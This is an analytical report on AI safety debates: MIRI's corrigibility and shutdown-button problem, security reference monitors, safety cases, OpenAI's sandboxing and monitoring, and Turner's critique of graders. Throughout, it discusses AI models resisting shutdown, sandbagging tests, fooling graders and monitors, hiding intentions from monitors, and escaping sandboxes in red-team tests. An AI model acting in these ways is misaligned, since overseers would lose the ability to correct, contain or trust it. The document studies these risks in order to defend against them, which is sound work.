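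Shah also argues that a detector used to stop a hostile AI from arising during training needs a very low failure rate rather than resistance to attack, at least if progress is gradual. While the detector works, no strong attacker exists to fight it, but one random failure could create such an attacker, and the mistake would then be hard to correct. For example, a detector that failed in 0.1% of training runs would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent runs. If Shah is right, part of the main defence may need extreme reliability against random failure, which is still a severe demand but one that engineers know better how to measure.

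### How much safety would be enough

At the start of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it carries out a "pivotal" task. Such a task is large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He isn't asking for a proof, for a superintelligence with exactly human values, or for certainty that the AI won't kill everyone. MIRI kept this passage almost unchanged in a later edition of the essay.

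Accepting a 50% risk of a billion deaths seems inconsistent with demanding an unassailable defence. Most likely, the essay states the result Yudkowsky would accept, while Coral describes how to design for it. He writes that he no longer cares how anybody achieves the result, so he would have to accept a series of weak safeguards if someone gave good reason to believe they would leave survivors. But he doesn't expect such safeguards to work. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that keeping an AI in a box can only succeed with relatively weak AGIs, because "the human operators are not secure systems" and a superintelligence could influence them in ways they wouldn't understand even if they saw the plan.

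He also guesses that anyone who could bring the chance of everyone dying below rough certainty could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. That would be surprising if each safeguard removed a little of the risk, but it makes more sense if a sound main defence would remove most of the risk and nothing else would remove much.

Yudkowsky thinks such a defence is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he expects them to need several untested ideas to work on the first critical try, when failure kills everyone. He likens a running AGI to a reactor core that melts down unless somebody actively maintains the properties that make it safe. This suggests that the main defence in AI would be harder to maintain than a hash, which doesn't become easier to reverse when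 the computer around it learns something.

### The main defence that nobody has

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, took the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, describes the goal as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". "Reliably" suggests a stricter standard than the 50% of 2022, but still some way short of perfection. Another part, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, objects to the term "AI control" because it suggests making an AI that wants bad things and forcing it to do good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make an AI that is friendly from the start.

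They don't expect developers to get an AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt. In their most optimistic scenario, developers improve those goals step by step while the AI stays aligned enough to avoid catastrophe at each level of capability. The main defence could then be corrigibility, a disposition to let people correct the AI or shut it down. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints parts of the supplement, explains why they want this disposition in the AI itself. Developers need outside safeguards when the AI's goals are wrong, but an AI with the wrong goals has an incentive to find loopholes in those safeguards.

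The obvious objection is that, as the view's own proponents say, nobody knows how to build such a main defence. Arbital calls the implementation of its rule "a major open problem", and the supplement reports that MIRI failed to solve a very small version of it. In that version, the AI should maximise a score U₁ for following instructions until somebody presses a button, and then a score U₂ for shutting down cleanly. An AI that maximises only U₁ will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, because shutting down lowers its U₁ score.

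A natural repair is to give the AI one combined score, V, which equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. Let *p* be the chance of a press, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the scores that the AI expects without a press and with one. The AI then expects

V = (1 − *p*)*E*₁ + *pE*₂,

and each increase in *p* changes this in proportion to *E*₂ − *E*₁. If *E*₂ is larger, the AI has a reason to frighten the user into pressing the button. If *E*₁ is larger, it has a reason to prevent the press. The designers can scale the scores so that both equal, say, 10, and for a moment the AI won't care. But if a setback then cuts *E*₁ to 5, making a press 10 percentage points more likely gains the AI half a point.

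Some further repairs are equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to make sure that any setback would frighten the user into pressing it. Because it believes the button can't be pressed, it can then conclude that the setback won't happen. MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, one of whom had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody found a really good answer. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* concedes that the world has put far less effort into this than into string theory, and that real AIs don't have scores that programmers can set at will. The failures show that several simple formulas don't work, but they leave open whether training could produce a corrigible network.

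Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce rough substitutes for corrigibility, which look right in tests and go wrong as the AI grows more capable. *AGI Ruin* adds that current methods offer no general way to give a system a particular inner property or verify that it has one. Shah is more hopeful. In the discussion under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he thinks that many slightly different kinds of training would lead to an AI that accepts correction, because it is easy to learn facts such as that people don't want to die. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position in between. It is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might still refuse to seize power, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on that.

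Experiments haven't settled the matter. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a test in which the AI safety organisation Palisade Research reported that models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, as theorists had long predicted. According to the commenter, the researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. That weakens one piece of evidence that today's models resist shutdown, but it doesn't provide a way to make later models accept shutdown. Max Harms, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, proposes training an AI to be corrigible and nothing else, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist. He says essentially nobody has tested the idea.

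Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence now. Lawfare's review of their book calls this drastic response the defining feature of their outlook. Their conclusion follows from their standard, under which a plan fails if its main defence doesn't exist, whatever its fallbacks.

The objection is harder to answer when a developer means to go ahead anyway. Coral could dismiss the twenty amateur codes because the amateur could have used a professional one, but no developer has a corrigible superintelligence to use instead. Her rule is still good advice about what to work on, but a developer can't use it to judge how much protection weaker defences provide in the meantime. They may provide a fair amount against AIs that are still too weak to defeat them, which even Yudkowsky's remark about boxing allows.

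## The view that only the whole system must hold, against a stated threat

Computer-security engineers have long had to build safe systems out of parts they couldn't trust. They ask only whether the whole system preserves a stated property under a stated threat, so some parts may fail. To show that the system holds, they usually pick a few parts that must not fail and argue that those are enough, which sounds like Coral's main defence. But Yudkowsky wants the AI's own motives to be the main defence, whereas engineers put theirs outside the program they distrust and assume that the program may do anything.

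### Programs that anyone may write

The classic version of this approach comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Many of them would write their own programs, and any of them might be a spy. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported a specialist panel's conclusion that no system on sale could do the job, because the designers had planned for accidents and dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. (This is James P. Anderson, a consultant, not the co-author of *Programming Satan's Computer*.) In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson warns against assuming that a system is secure because it protects users from each other's buggy programs, because a hostile user can set out to take over the operating system that keeps the programs apart.

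The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a checker that runs whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, and looks up what the program's user is allowed to do. Let M(*u*, *f*) be the set of actions that user *u* may perform on file *f*. The property to protect is that no program working for *u* ever does anything to *f* that isn't in M(*u*, *f*). If a clerk may read the payroll but not change it, M(clerk, payroll) contains only "read", and the checker refuses every attempt by the clerk's programs to write to it, whether those programs are careless or a spy wrote them.

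This works only if nobody can tamper with the checker, no program can go around it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Because no program may go around the checker, Anderson counts any programs the designers exempt from checking as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small. The checker must be small because without a complete analysis nobody has grounds for calling the system secure.

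Anderson applied these tests to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. If the operating system is itself counted as the checker, then the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

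An invented example shows why a checker's size matters so much. Suppose programmers leave an average of one exploitable error in every 10,000 instructions, scattered at random. A checker with 300,000 instructions has 30 errors on average, and the chance that it has none is e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A checker with 5,000 instructions has half an error on average and a 61% chance of having none. Those are still poor odds, but a few people can read 5,000 instructions and look for errors.

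In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use won't reveal a faulty access path, because ordinary users don't try to do forbidden things. They therefore recommend inspecting the protection software line by line, which is practical only if the design is small and simple. Weissman's *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* describes a working system with a similar design, in which the security controls formed a separate part so that people could scrutinise them.

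### The parts on the list

A reference monitor is part of a system's trusted computing base, the set of parts that Qubes keeps small. MITRE, an American research organisation, used the term "trusted computing base" in a specification from around 1980 for all of an operating system's access controls. The idea became central to the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), officially *DoD Standard 5200.28* and better known as the Orange Book, which covers hardware and firmware as well as software. According to its preface, the standard sorts products into four divisions of increasing protection. A product's rating doesn't settle whether it is secure enough for a particular environment. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) accompanies separate guidance on applying the criteria in specific environments.

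A "trusted" part is one whose failure can break the system. The word is misleading because it describes the part's role, not its quality. Any trusted part can break the system, so designers want as few as possible, and they don't have to secure the rest. Anderson's study considered a design in which a small control program gives each user a simulated computer that can run any operating system. Qubes later used the same idea.

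The list is usually longer than it first appears. Anderson admits that the reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The tools that turn source code into a running program belong on the list too, since someone could have hidden a "trap door" in them. The builders must either certify these tools or check their output independently. Anyone who could insert a trap door also belongs on the list, which is why Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the security software in a secure place.

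Saltzer and Schroeder give another example of how the list grows. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, can read a certain file, one must check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permission, and whether he can change who may change it. In the company whose AI writes server software, the list of approvers may be a file on a server. If the AI can propose changes to that file, someone who accepts a harmless-looking edit may appoint a new approver without realizing it.

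The current American guide on the subject, *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (*NIST SP 800-160*), covers far more than access control. In it, Ross, McEvilley and Winstead (2022) treat security as a property that engineers build into a system throughout its life, not as a collection of controls added after the design. They also want a part's trustworthiness to match the harm its failure would cause. The company would then need strong evidence that the program that releases changes is trustworthy, and very little evidence about the one that tidies code comments.

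### A rule that a small program can check

The company could make its sandbox into something close to a reference monitor. The sandbox would enforce the rule that dealt with the crashing monitor, releasing only what both the approver and the monitor have passed. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of rule a fail-safe default. A short program can enforce it, however incompetent or hostile the trained model is.

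However, the company wants to protect a different property, which is that no change goes live if it gives outsiders control of the servers. Whether a change does that depends on what the code means, which the sandbox can't look up in a table. The approver and the monitor have to judge it, so both, or at least the two together, belong to the trusted computing base. Neither is small enough to verify in Anderson's sense. People can't analyse a human approver completely, and an AI monitor is a neural network that may have billions of parameters.

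The company could instead protect something simpler by letting AI-written changes run only on servers that hold no customer data and can't connect to its other machines. A bad change might then give an outsider control of those servers but nothing else. Anderson suggested a similar compromise for the Air Force. Existing Honeywell machines could answer database queries from people with different clearances, as long as the query program checked each request and the users couldn't write programs. Even then he saw a risk of trap doors, so everyone who built or maintained the system would have to be cleared. This compromise gave up some of the machines' usefulness for safety, and AI companies face the same tradeoff when they decide what an AI may access or change.

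### What the safety cases rely on

The safety case is the closest equivalent in AI to Anderson's procedure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". This standard applies to the whole system, and only in the stated context.

Clymer and colleagues sort such arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Each argument has its own trusted parts. An argument from inability depends on accurate tests of the AI's abilities. If the tests underestimate those abilities, the argument fails, because it includes nothing to restrain a capable AI.

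An online guide titled *Safety Cases*, apparently based on Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, makes finer distinctions between kinds of safety case. In a control safety case, the developer assumes that the model may try to do harm and claims that someone or something would notice and correct it in time. Monitoring and tests of the controls supply the evidence. In an understanding safety case, the developer claims to have analysed the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. In an incentives safety case, the developer claims that training gave the model the intended goal, and must address the possibility that the model learned a different goal or will behave differently in situations unlike its training.

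If a tester fools the monitor at the company with the AI-written software, the company's control safety case may fail. An incentives safety case would be unaffected because it doesn't rely on the monitor, but an error in the reward model could invalidate it without affecting the control case. A company that says only that it has a safety case hasn't said which of these discoveries would change its mind.

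Anthropic's researchers begin their 2024 sketches of safety cases by stating the threat. They assume that a model might be able to cause a catastrophe, and that its developer can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Under those assumptions, a poor test result doesn't by itself show that the model is weak. A developer who wants to use such a result needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

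### What OpenAI relies on at each stage

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its standard as a level of risk. A system with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk before deploying it. A system with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs such safeguards during development as well. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

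OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because AI develops unexpected complexity at each new level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

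The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main proposals, which cover training but not deployment. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, contain it in well-tested sandboxes and monitor what it does. If the monitoring detects a serious problem, it should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also attack every service the model could reach during training, even a stored copy of web pages, and keep records of the model's activity that nobody can alter. These last two proposals add easily forgotten parts to the list of what must be trusted, much as Anderson did with the tools that build a program.

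thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an outside commentary, doubts that the proposals would necessarily be enough but considers them far ahead of present practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the protections OpenAI relies on change between stages. During training, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It mainly wants to ensure that the model never reaches the live internet, which is a fairly simple property. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers isolate the whole cluster. After training, employees and then customers give the model more access, and OpenAI relies increasingly on alignment and on controls around the model. At each stage, it asks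 whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI calls alignment training its first line of defence. In Coral's vocabulary, that would mean the defence the design relies on, but during training OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. Alignment training seems to be first only in that it acts earliest. Once the model is in use, OpenAI's approach moves closer to Yudkowsky's, because a model with wide access can do harm through actions that the controls permit.

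OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. Anderson would have accepted any flaws they found, but he wouldn't have been reassured if they found none. He wrote that when a "tiger team" of hired attackers fails, the security of the system is unknown. One reason he gave was that the result depends on the team's skill. OpenAI partly answers this by using testers about as capable as the models it needs to contain, provided that the testers try their hardest. But Anderson also objected that fixing every flaw a team finds doesn't show that the team found them all, and better attackers don't remove that problem.

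If a layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to help prevent the harm, limit it or alert people to it. But it doesn't treat every layer as optional. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring and other controls would deal with those faults, but its decision depended on evidence of alignment.

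### Threats that disappear by definition

A whole-system claim is only as good as the threat it names, and a designer can make almost any system pass by naming a weak one. Anderson describes how the armed forces once did this by giving every user of a machine clearance for the most secret information on it, which eliminated the threat from inside "by definition". A cleared user could still have been a spy, but the designers no longer had to plan for one. This worked tolerably while the users were few and the military could vet them, but it was useless once uncleared people shared the machine.

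OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar gap. It listed "Undermining Safeguards" and deliberate underperformance as research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models. A developer could therefore have met the framework's requirements for tracked capabilities without a settled account of how the model itself might attack the safeguards. Because OpenAI published these details, outsiders could find the gap more easily than they could have in a general promise to keep its models safe.

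Developers who name the attacker must also be able to measure how capable it is. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, covers a later proposal that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could become a better attacker without crossing the perplexity threshold, so developers would depend heavily on the other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside it.

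Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such gaps are hard to avoid. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, so its designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They warn that concentrating on a few mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the whole system, as it did for Arbital's fortress builder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests, but these cover only the kinds of failure it has seen or thought of since.

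### What a layer may be excused from

Even with a clear threat, a developer can use the whole-system standard to excuse any weak part. If one tester defeats the monitor and another gets out of the sandbox, the developer can answer the first by pointing to the sandbox and the second by pointing to the monitor. Each answer may be reasonable alone, but together they mean that no flaw found in a single part would count against the plan.

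The remedy is to state in advance which failures the system can survive. OpenAI organises its protections around four layers. If each layer either holds or fails, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A system that survives the loss of any one layer is safe in five of them: the one where all four layers hold and the four where exactly one fails. A useful safety case would identify which of the other 11 are also safe and explain why the rest are unlikely enough to accept. OpenAI's claim that the remaining layers would "help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us" is weaker than a claim that the system would survive any single loss, since an alert may come after the harm.

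An alert's value depends on its speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff would then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A model might therefore have up to an hour to finish what it was doing. That could be acceptable if the sandbox can be relied on to hold for the hour, but the safety case must then list the sandbox as a trusted part. The automatic pause that OpenAI proposed in September would shorten the wait.

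Anderson's rule that nothing may bypass the checker also applies here. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it judged riskiest, but widened it after a security incident in July. It now monitors its most advanced models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Wherever it doesn't monitor, something else has to keep the system safe, and a safety case should specify what.

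The monitor may also depend on the model it watches. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat than when it leaves this out. If the monitor works only if the model writes honestly, then the model belongs on the trusted list, even though the argument was supposed to allow for a hostile model. The September proposals are meant to protect this honesty by hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training, because training might otherwise reward models for leaving out their bad intentions. That seems a sensible precaution, but the model still writes the reasoning, so the reasoning isn't tamper-proof.

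Anderson wanted designers to define the threats first, then model a system that withstands them, and only then build it. For AI, this order matters mostly because it stops a developer from choosing the threat after seeing which attacks succeed. If a tester fools the developer's monitor, the developer should be able to produce a document, written before the test, that specifies whether the monitor was allowed to fail.

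## The view that a better design removes the need for robust parts

The views so far disagree about which parts of a system must withstand attack, but all expect some part to face strong optimisation pressure. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers often create that pressure themselves. He prefers designs in which nothing searches for weak points in a part that nobody knows how to make robust.

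### A search for the grader's mistakes

Turner criticises a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. Their grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train the actor until its only goal is to propose a plan with the highest possible score.

Such an actor doesn't care about diamonds. That makes no difference as long as making diamonds is the only way it can think of to get a high score. But every grader makes mistakes, and a plan that the grader overrates serves the actor just as well as one that makes diamonds.

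Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, he would behave the same either way. But a boy who cares about her ratings chooses plans by imagining how she would rate them, and he finds that the imagined rating is slightly higher if a plan keeps him near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. When he is far cleverer, he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets an imagined rating of ten million, whereas ordinary good behaviour gets eight or nine.

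This failure differs from AIXI seizing its reward signal, because the boy never interferes with his mother. The grader doesn't have to exist, since an actor that wants the plan Albert Einstein would have rated highest has the same reason to look for plans that would have fooled Einstein.

The underlying effect is called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring of *n* plans is selecting for errors in the scores as well as for good plans, and the errors matter more as *n* grows. Suppose that one plan in a billion fools the grader into giving it a score of ten million, while the rest score 8 or 9. Someone who considers three plans will almost certainly not come across one that fools the grader. A program that considers ten billion random plans will find at least one with a probability of about 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or more than 99.99%, and will choose it for its high score. An actor that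 understands how the grader works could find one much sooner, just as the attacker who timed the password program didn't have to guess blindly.

Turner develops the argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). This design requires finding a grader that is safe to maximise (outer alignment) and making the actor care only about the grader's score (inner alignment). Success at inner alignment makes any mistake in outer alignment more dangerous. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real tasks will have inputs that fool them, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially, the actor may be superintelligent and real tasks have no crisp definition. He is about 90% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against its actor, even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. When the inventor of a plan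 knows how the judge works and is trying to fool it, Turner doubts the common hope that judging the plan is easier than inventing it.

Turner then points out that simple goals don't seem to help. Nobody has found a grader for making diamonds, or even for duplicating a single strawberry, that is safe to maximise. If the difficulty came from the complexity of human values, these goals should be easier. He concludes that much of the difficulty comes from the design.

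That is the weakest step so far, because we would expect the same failures if aligning a powerful AI were hard for every goal. Turner accepts that the failures at first look like evidence of this. To show that the design is to blame, he needs another design that avoids the problem.

His criticism also has limits. If a grader gives a score of 1 to a single plan that the designers wrote out in full and 0 to everything else, an actor has nothing to exploit. An actor that can choose between only a few actions is also fairly safe, though Turner thinks three paragraphs of English already allow enough choice for a smart actor to find something harmful. The problem arises when designers want a plan they couldn't have written themselves, which is usually why they want a powerful AI.

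### The boy who wants to work hard

Turner's alternative is to build an AI that values diamonds, as the first boy values hard work. He uses "value" to mean a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small habits, such as planning to get some when they are hungry and candy is within reach. Someone who lost one of these habits would still like candy. Nothing in that person's head produces a candy score that the rest of the brain tries to maximise.

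A value of this kind doesn't have to work in every situation. Turner describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and doesn't start out in that house, he can stay away from it and try to change. He would fail a test that covered every possible situation, but his other values can keep him out of the house.

Turner also argues that values influence what an agent thinks about. An AI that wants diamonds and can predict where its thinking will lead knows that looking for plans that fool its own judgement won't produce diamonds, so it has a reason not to look. It may still make mistakes. One reader suggested that the hard-working boy might read popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that the boy isn't searching for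 errors in his own judgement, so he should run into far fewer of them.

Turner's more relevant concession is that one of an agent's values can mislead another, as when a person who wants a golden laptop justifies buying it as a way to help the economy. He expects this to stop once an agent is smart enough to settle such conflicts internally, but that is a guess, since nobody has built such an agent. Until then, his design may also contain parts that look for each other's weaknesses.

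Turner supports this view with the non-adversarial principle, which is also behind Yudkowsky's demand for an AI that doesn't look for a way out. A design in which an actor tries to fool a grader, and the grader tries not to be fooled, violates the principle because two parts of one machine work against each other. But Turner is less strict than Yudkowsky and concludes that if nothing inside the AI is attacking its values, they can be good without being able to withstand every attack.

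He doesn't object to using a grader during training. He proposes taking a model already trained on a large body of data and rewarding it whenever it collects a diamond. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. At the company whose AI writes server software, the reward model could therefore measure good code imperfectly and still produce an AI that values good code. The company would have to worry about what the reward model's errors had taught the AI, but an AI that didn't care about its score would have no reason to look for more errors.

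### Where good values come from

Rohin Shah, the critic of Yudkowsky's approach mentioned earlier, accepts the point about graders but asks what the alternative achieves. Any useful AI will act on plans that something has selected very strongly, and there has to be a reason why that selection favours good outcomes. An AI might trick a grader, but using learned values instead brings the danger that training produces the wrong ones. Shah asks why the mother would get a boy who values hard work, rather than one who values difficult challenges, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

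Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. If an AI lost the habit of adjusting its plans to include more diamonds, it would just adjust fewer plans. Shah answered that he was worried about wrong habits, not missing ones. Suppose the trainers mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the AI for it. The AI may learn to value plans that produce pictures. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later cover the universe in clear quartz. In Turner's own account, values direct the AI's intelligence, so the AI would use all of its intelligence to pursue a wrong value.

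Shah seems right about this. Turner's distinction between steering a search and being its target explains why an AI wouldn't try to fool its own values. It doesn't show that those values match what its designers wanted. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar point. An AI may pursue diamonds as it understands them and come up with what it considers an excellent new way to make them, while its designers see it exploiting a loophole in the word "diamond". Leaving the designers out of the description makes the conflict seem to disappear. (After talking to Byrnes, Turner blamed part of their disagreement on his own unclear writing. He explained that he objects to an AI that wants only a high score, and has no quarrel with one that uses scores to compare a few plans.)

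Turner's side still has an argument for preferring values to graders. One commenter pointed out that training can give any AI a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI that pursues a grader's score has a second problem, because the score differs from the thing it is supposed to measure. Shah replied that two small gaps may be better than one large one. For instance, if an AI maximised Shah's opinion of its plans, he would worry very little about whether his values were good enough. His concern would be whether a plan could deceive him. But a deceptive plan might create a very large gap between his opinion of the plan and its actual value, and an AI with enough plans to choose from needs to find only one that he badly overrates.

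Shah and Turner agree more about practice than these exchanges suggest. Shah expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals of the kind Turner wants. He would still work on better ways for people to judge an AI's plans, because those methods could also reveal that it has learned a subtly wrong value. Turner thinks researchers would waste much of that effort if they tried to make a grader that nobody can exploit.

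### Whether training thinks back

Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas about values with Turner, used them in 2023 to object to the security mindset. He takes it to mean that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research. Pope argues that they aren't, because no clever adversary is trying to defeat the training process. As he wrote in a later comment, the laws governing training are not "thinking back". If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none, but if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the mathematics of training won't change to make the method worse.

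He accepts that designers would need the security mindset against a badly misaligned AI, since it would be an adversary, and that users attack AI systems after release. But he notes that ChatGPT didn't try to jailbreak itself by steering ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He argues that good values can't require perfect resistance to attack, since enough pain or hunger could make any human behave badly. He would instead judge a person or an AI by whether they try to avoid such situations. He also thinks a parenting book based on the security mindset would be terrible.

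One reader replied that by "security mindset" Schneier and Yudkowsky mean a general habit of thought that applies to ant farms as much as to computers, whereas Pope seemed to be describing something closer to good programming practice. Another reader also distrusted the general habit, arguing that people remember the failures security experts correctly predict and forget the false alarms, which gives experts an incentive to list every conceivable problem.

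The first reader is right about the definition, but that answers only part of Pope's objection. One can ask which assumptions a training method depends on without treating the method as an enemy. Pope's argument is still a reason not to expect every training method to fail just because every security product eventually does.

His 99% is less reassuring if developers use the method many times. If each use is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 models turns out badly is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Relying on the 99% also means assuming that a success rate measured on weak models will hold for stronger ones. Pope's evidence came from the chatbots of 2023, and he noted that they couldn't yet do anything to protect themselves from attack.

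Another commenter agreed that training is neutral but did not think this settled the matter. Training searches for a program that scores well on the data and the scoring rule that people choose. The commenter believes that most choices that led to a capable AI would make it misaligned, and that it would then reason against its designers. The designers have to make these choices before any such adversary exists, so in this view they need the security mindset earlier than Pope allows, when they decide what to train for.

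Pope might reply that most choices aren't nearly so dangerous. He thinks researchers have made enormous progress towards AI that doesn't game its instructions, mainly by first training models on large amounts of text. He cites experiments in which more of this early training made the language model RoBERTa more likely to learn the proper linguistic rule from a small set of examples, rather than a shortcut. These results support his view that training can help a model understand what people intended, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI will want what they intended. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often ordinary training goes wrong, which experiments can help to answer.

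### How learning exposes a false assumption

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a forum post, argues that the pressure comes from learning when nobody is attacking. Developers rely on certain assumptions when they train an AI, for instance that it can't learn to do some undesirable thing. A more powerful learner is no threat to a true assumption, but it is more likely to discover that an assumption is false, or to learn something that follows from its being false. If an assumption is false, the developers would therefore be safer with a less capable AI, which puts them in the position of people facing an opponent, even though the AI has no hostile intentions.

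In one of the post's examples, the biologist Michael J. Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. Some groups had fewer offspring, as one might have expected, but others took longer to mature or ate more of each other's eggs and larvae. There were many ways to have few adults, so an observer who had thought of only one would have been surprised, even though no adversary was involved.

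In another example, close to this report's running example, developers train an AI programmer by rewarding good performance and penalising security holes in its code. It writes a program with a hole they can't detect, and they give it full marks. They have rewarded it for writing code with holes they can't see. The company's reward model could make the same mistake, and neither the reward model nor the trained model would need a goal of letting outsiders control the servers.

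A commenter on the post objected that a false assumption can cause harm whether or not the system discovers it, as a design mistake can in a nuclear reactor. The commenter added that an intelligent system may notice that an assumption is false and do nothing, or even tell people. The author answered that the important assumptions are about the learner, such as the belief that a model trained to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans.

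That answer meets the first half of the objection better than the second. If the developers are wrong about what the model will learn, better learning can make things worse. But a model can know about a hole in the sandbox without wanting to use it, and the post doesn't show that the model will become an attacker. It does give a good reason to examine assumptions before training a powerful model, which is enough to answer Pope if the security mindset is a habit of asking questions.

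### The wrong target and the different goal

One Arbital commenter accepted that a maximiser may maximise very well, but doubted that training would produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter was separating two problems: an AI pursuing a wrong target that its designers gave it, and an AI acquiring a goal that they never gave it.

Turner's actor is an example of the first problem. It does exactly what its designers built it to do, and they can avoid the problem by not building it. They need a grader that can withstand an unlimited search only if they build something that will carry out that search, and none of the replies refutes this part of his argument. Turner's claim that no such grader will ever be good enough is weaker. Shah points out that a grader can have errors as long as its particular actor can't exploit them, which seems achievable for a weak actor or one with few choices.

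Shah's boy who loves challenges is an example of the second problem, and Turner's design doesn't remove it. Turner admits that his account of how to train an AI to value diamonds has open questions, and he calls it a "plausible-to-me story". If the Arbital commenter is right that the second problem is speculative, Turner is offering a good trade. But training can do damage without producing malice, since an AI that is merely mistaken about what its trainers were rewarding could cover the universe in quartz.

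The exchange would change what the company's monitor and human approver have to withstand. If the trained model's goal is above all to have its changes accepted, it will look for changes that the monitor and the approver, as its graders, overrate. If its goal is for the servers to work safely, they have to catch its honest mistakes and any outside attacks, which is considerably easier. Both kinds of model would produce good changes most of the time, so the company can't use that to tell which kind it has.

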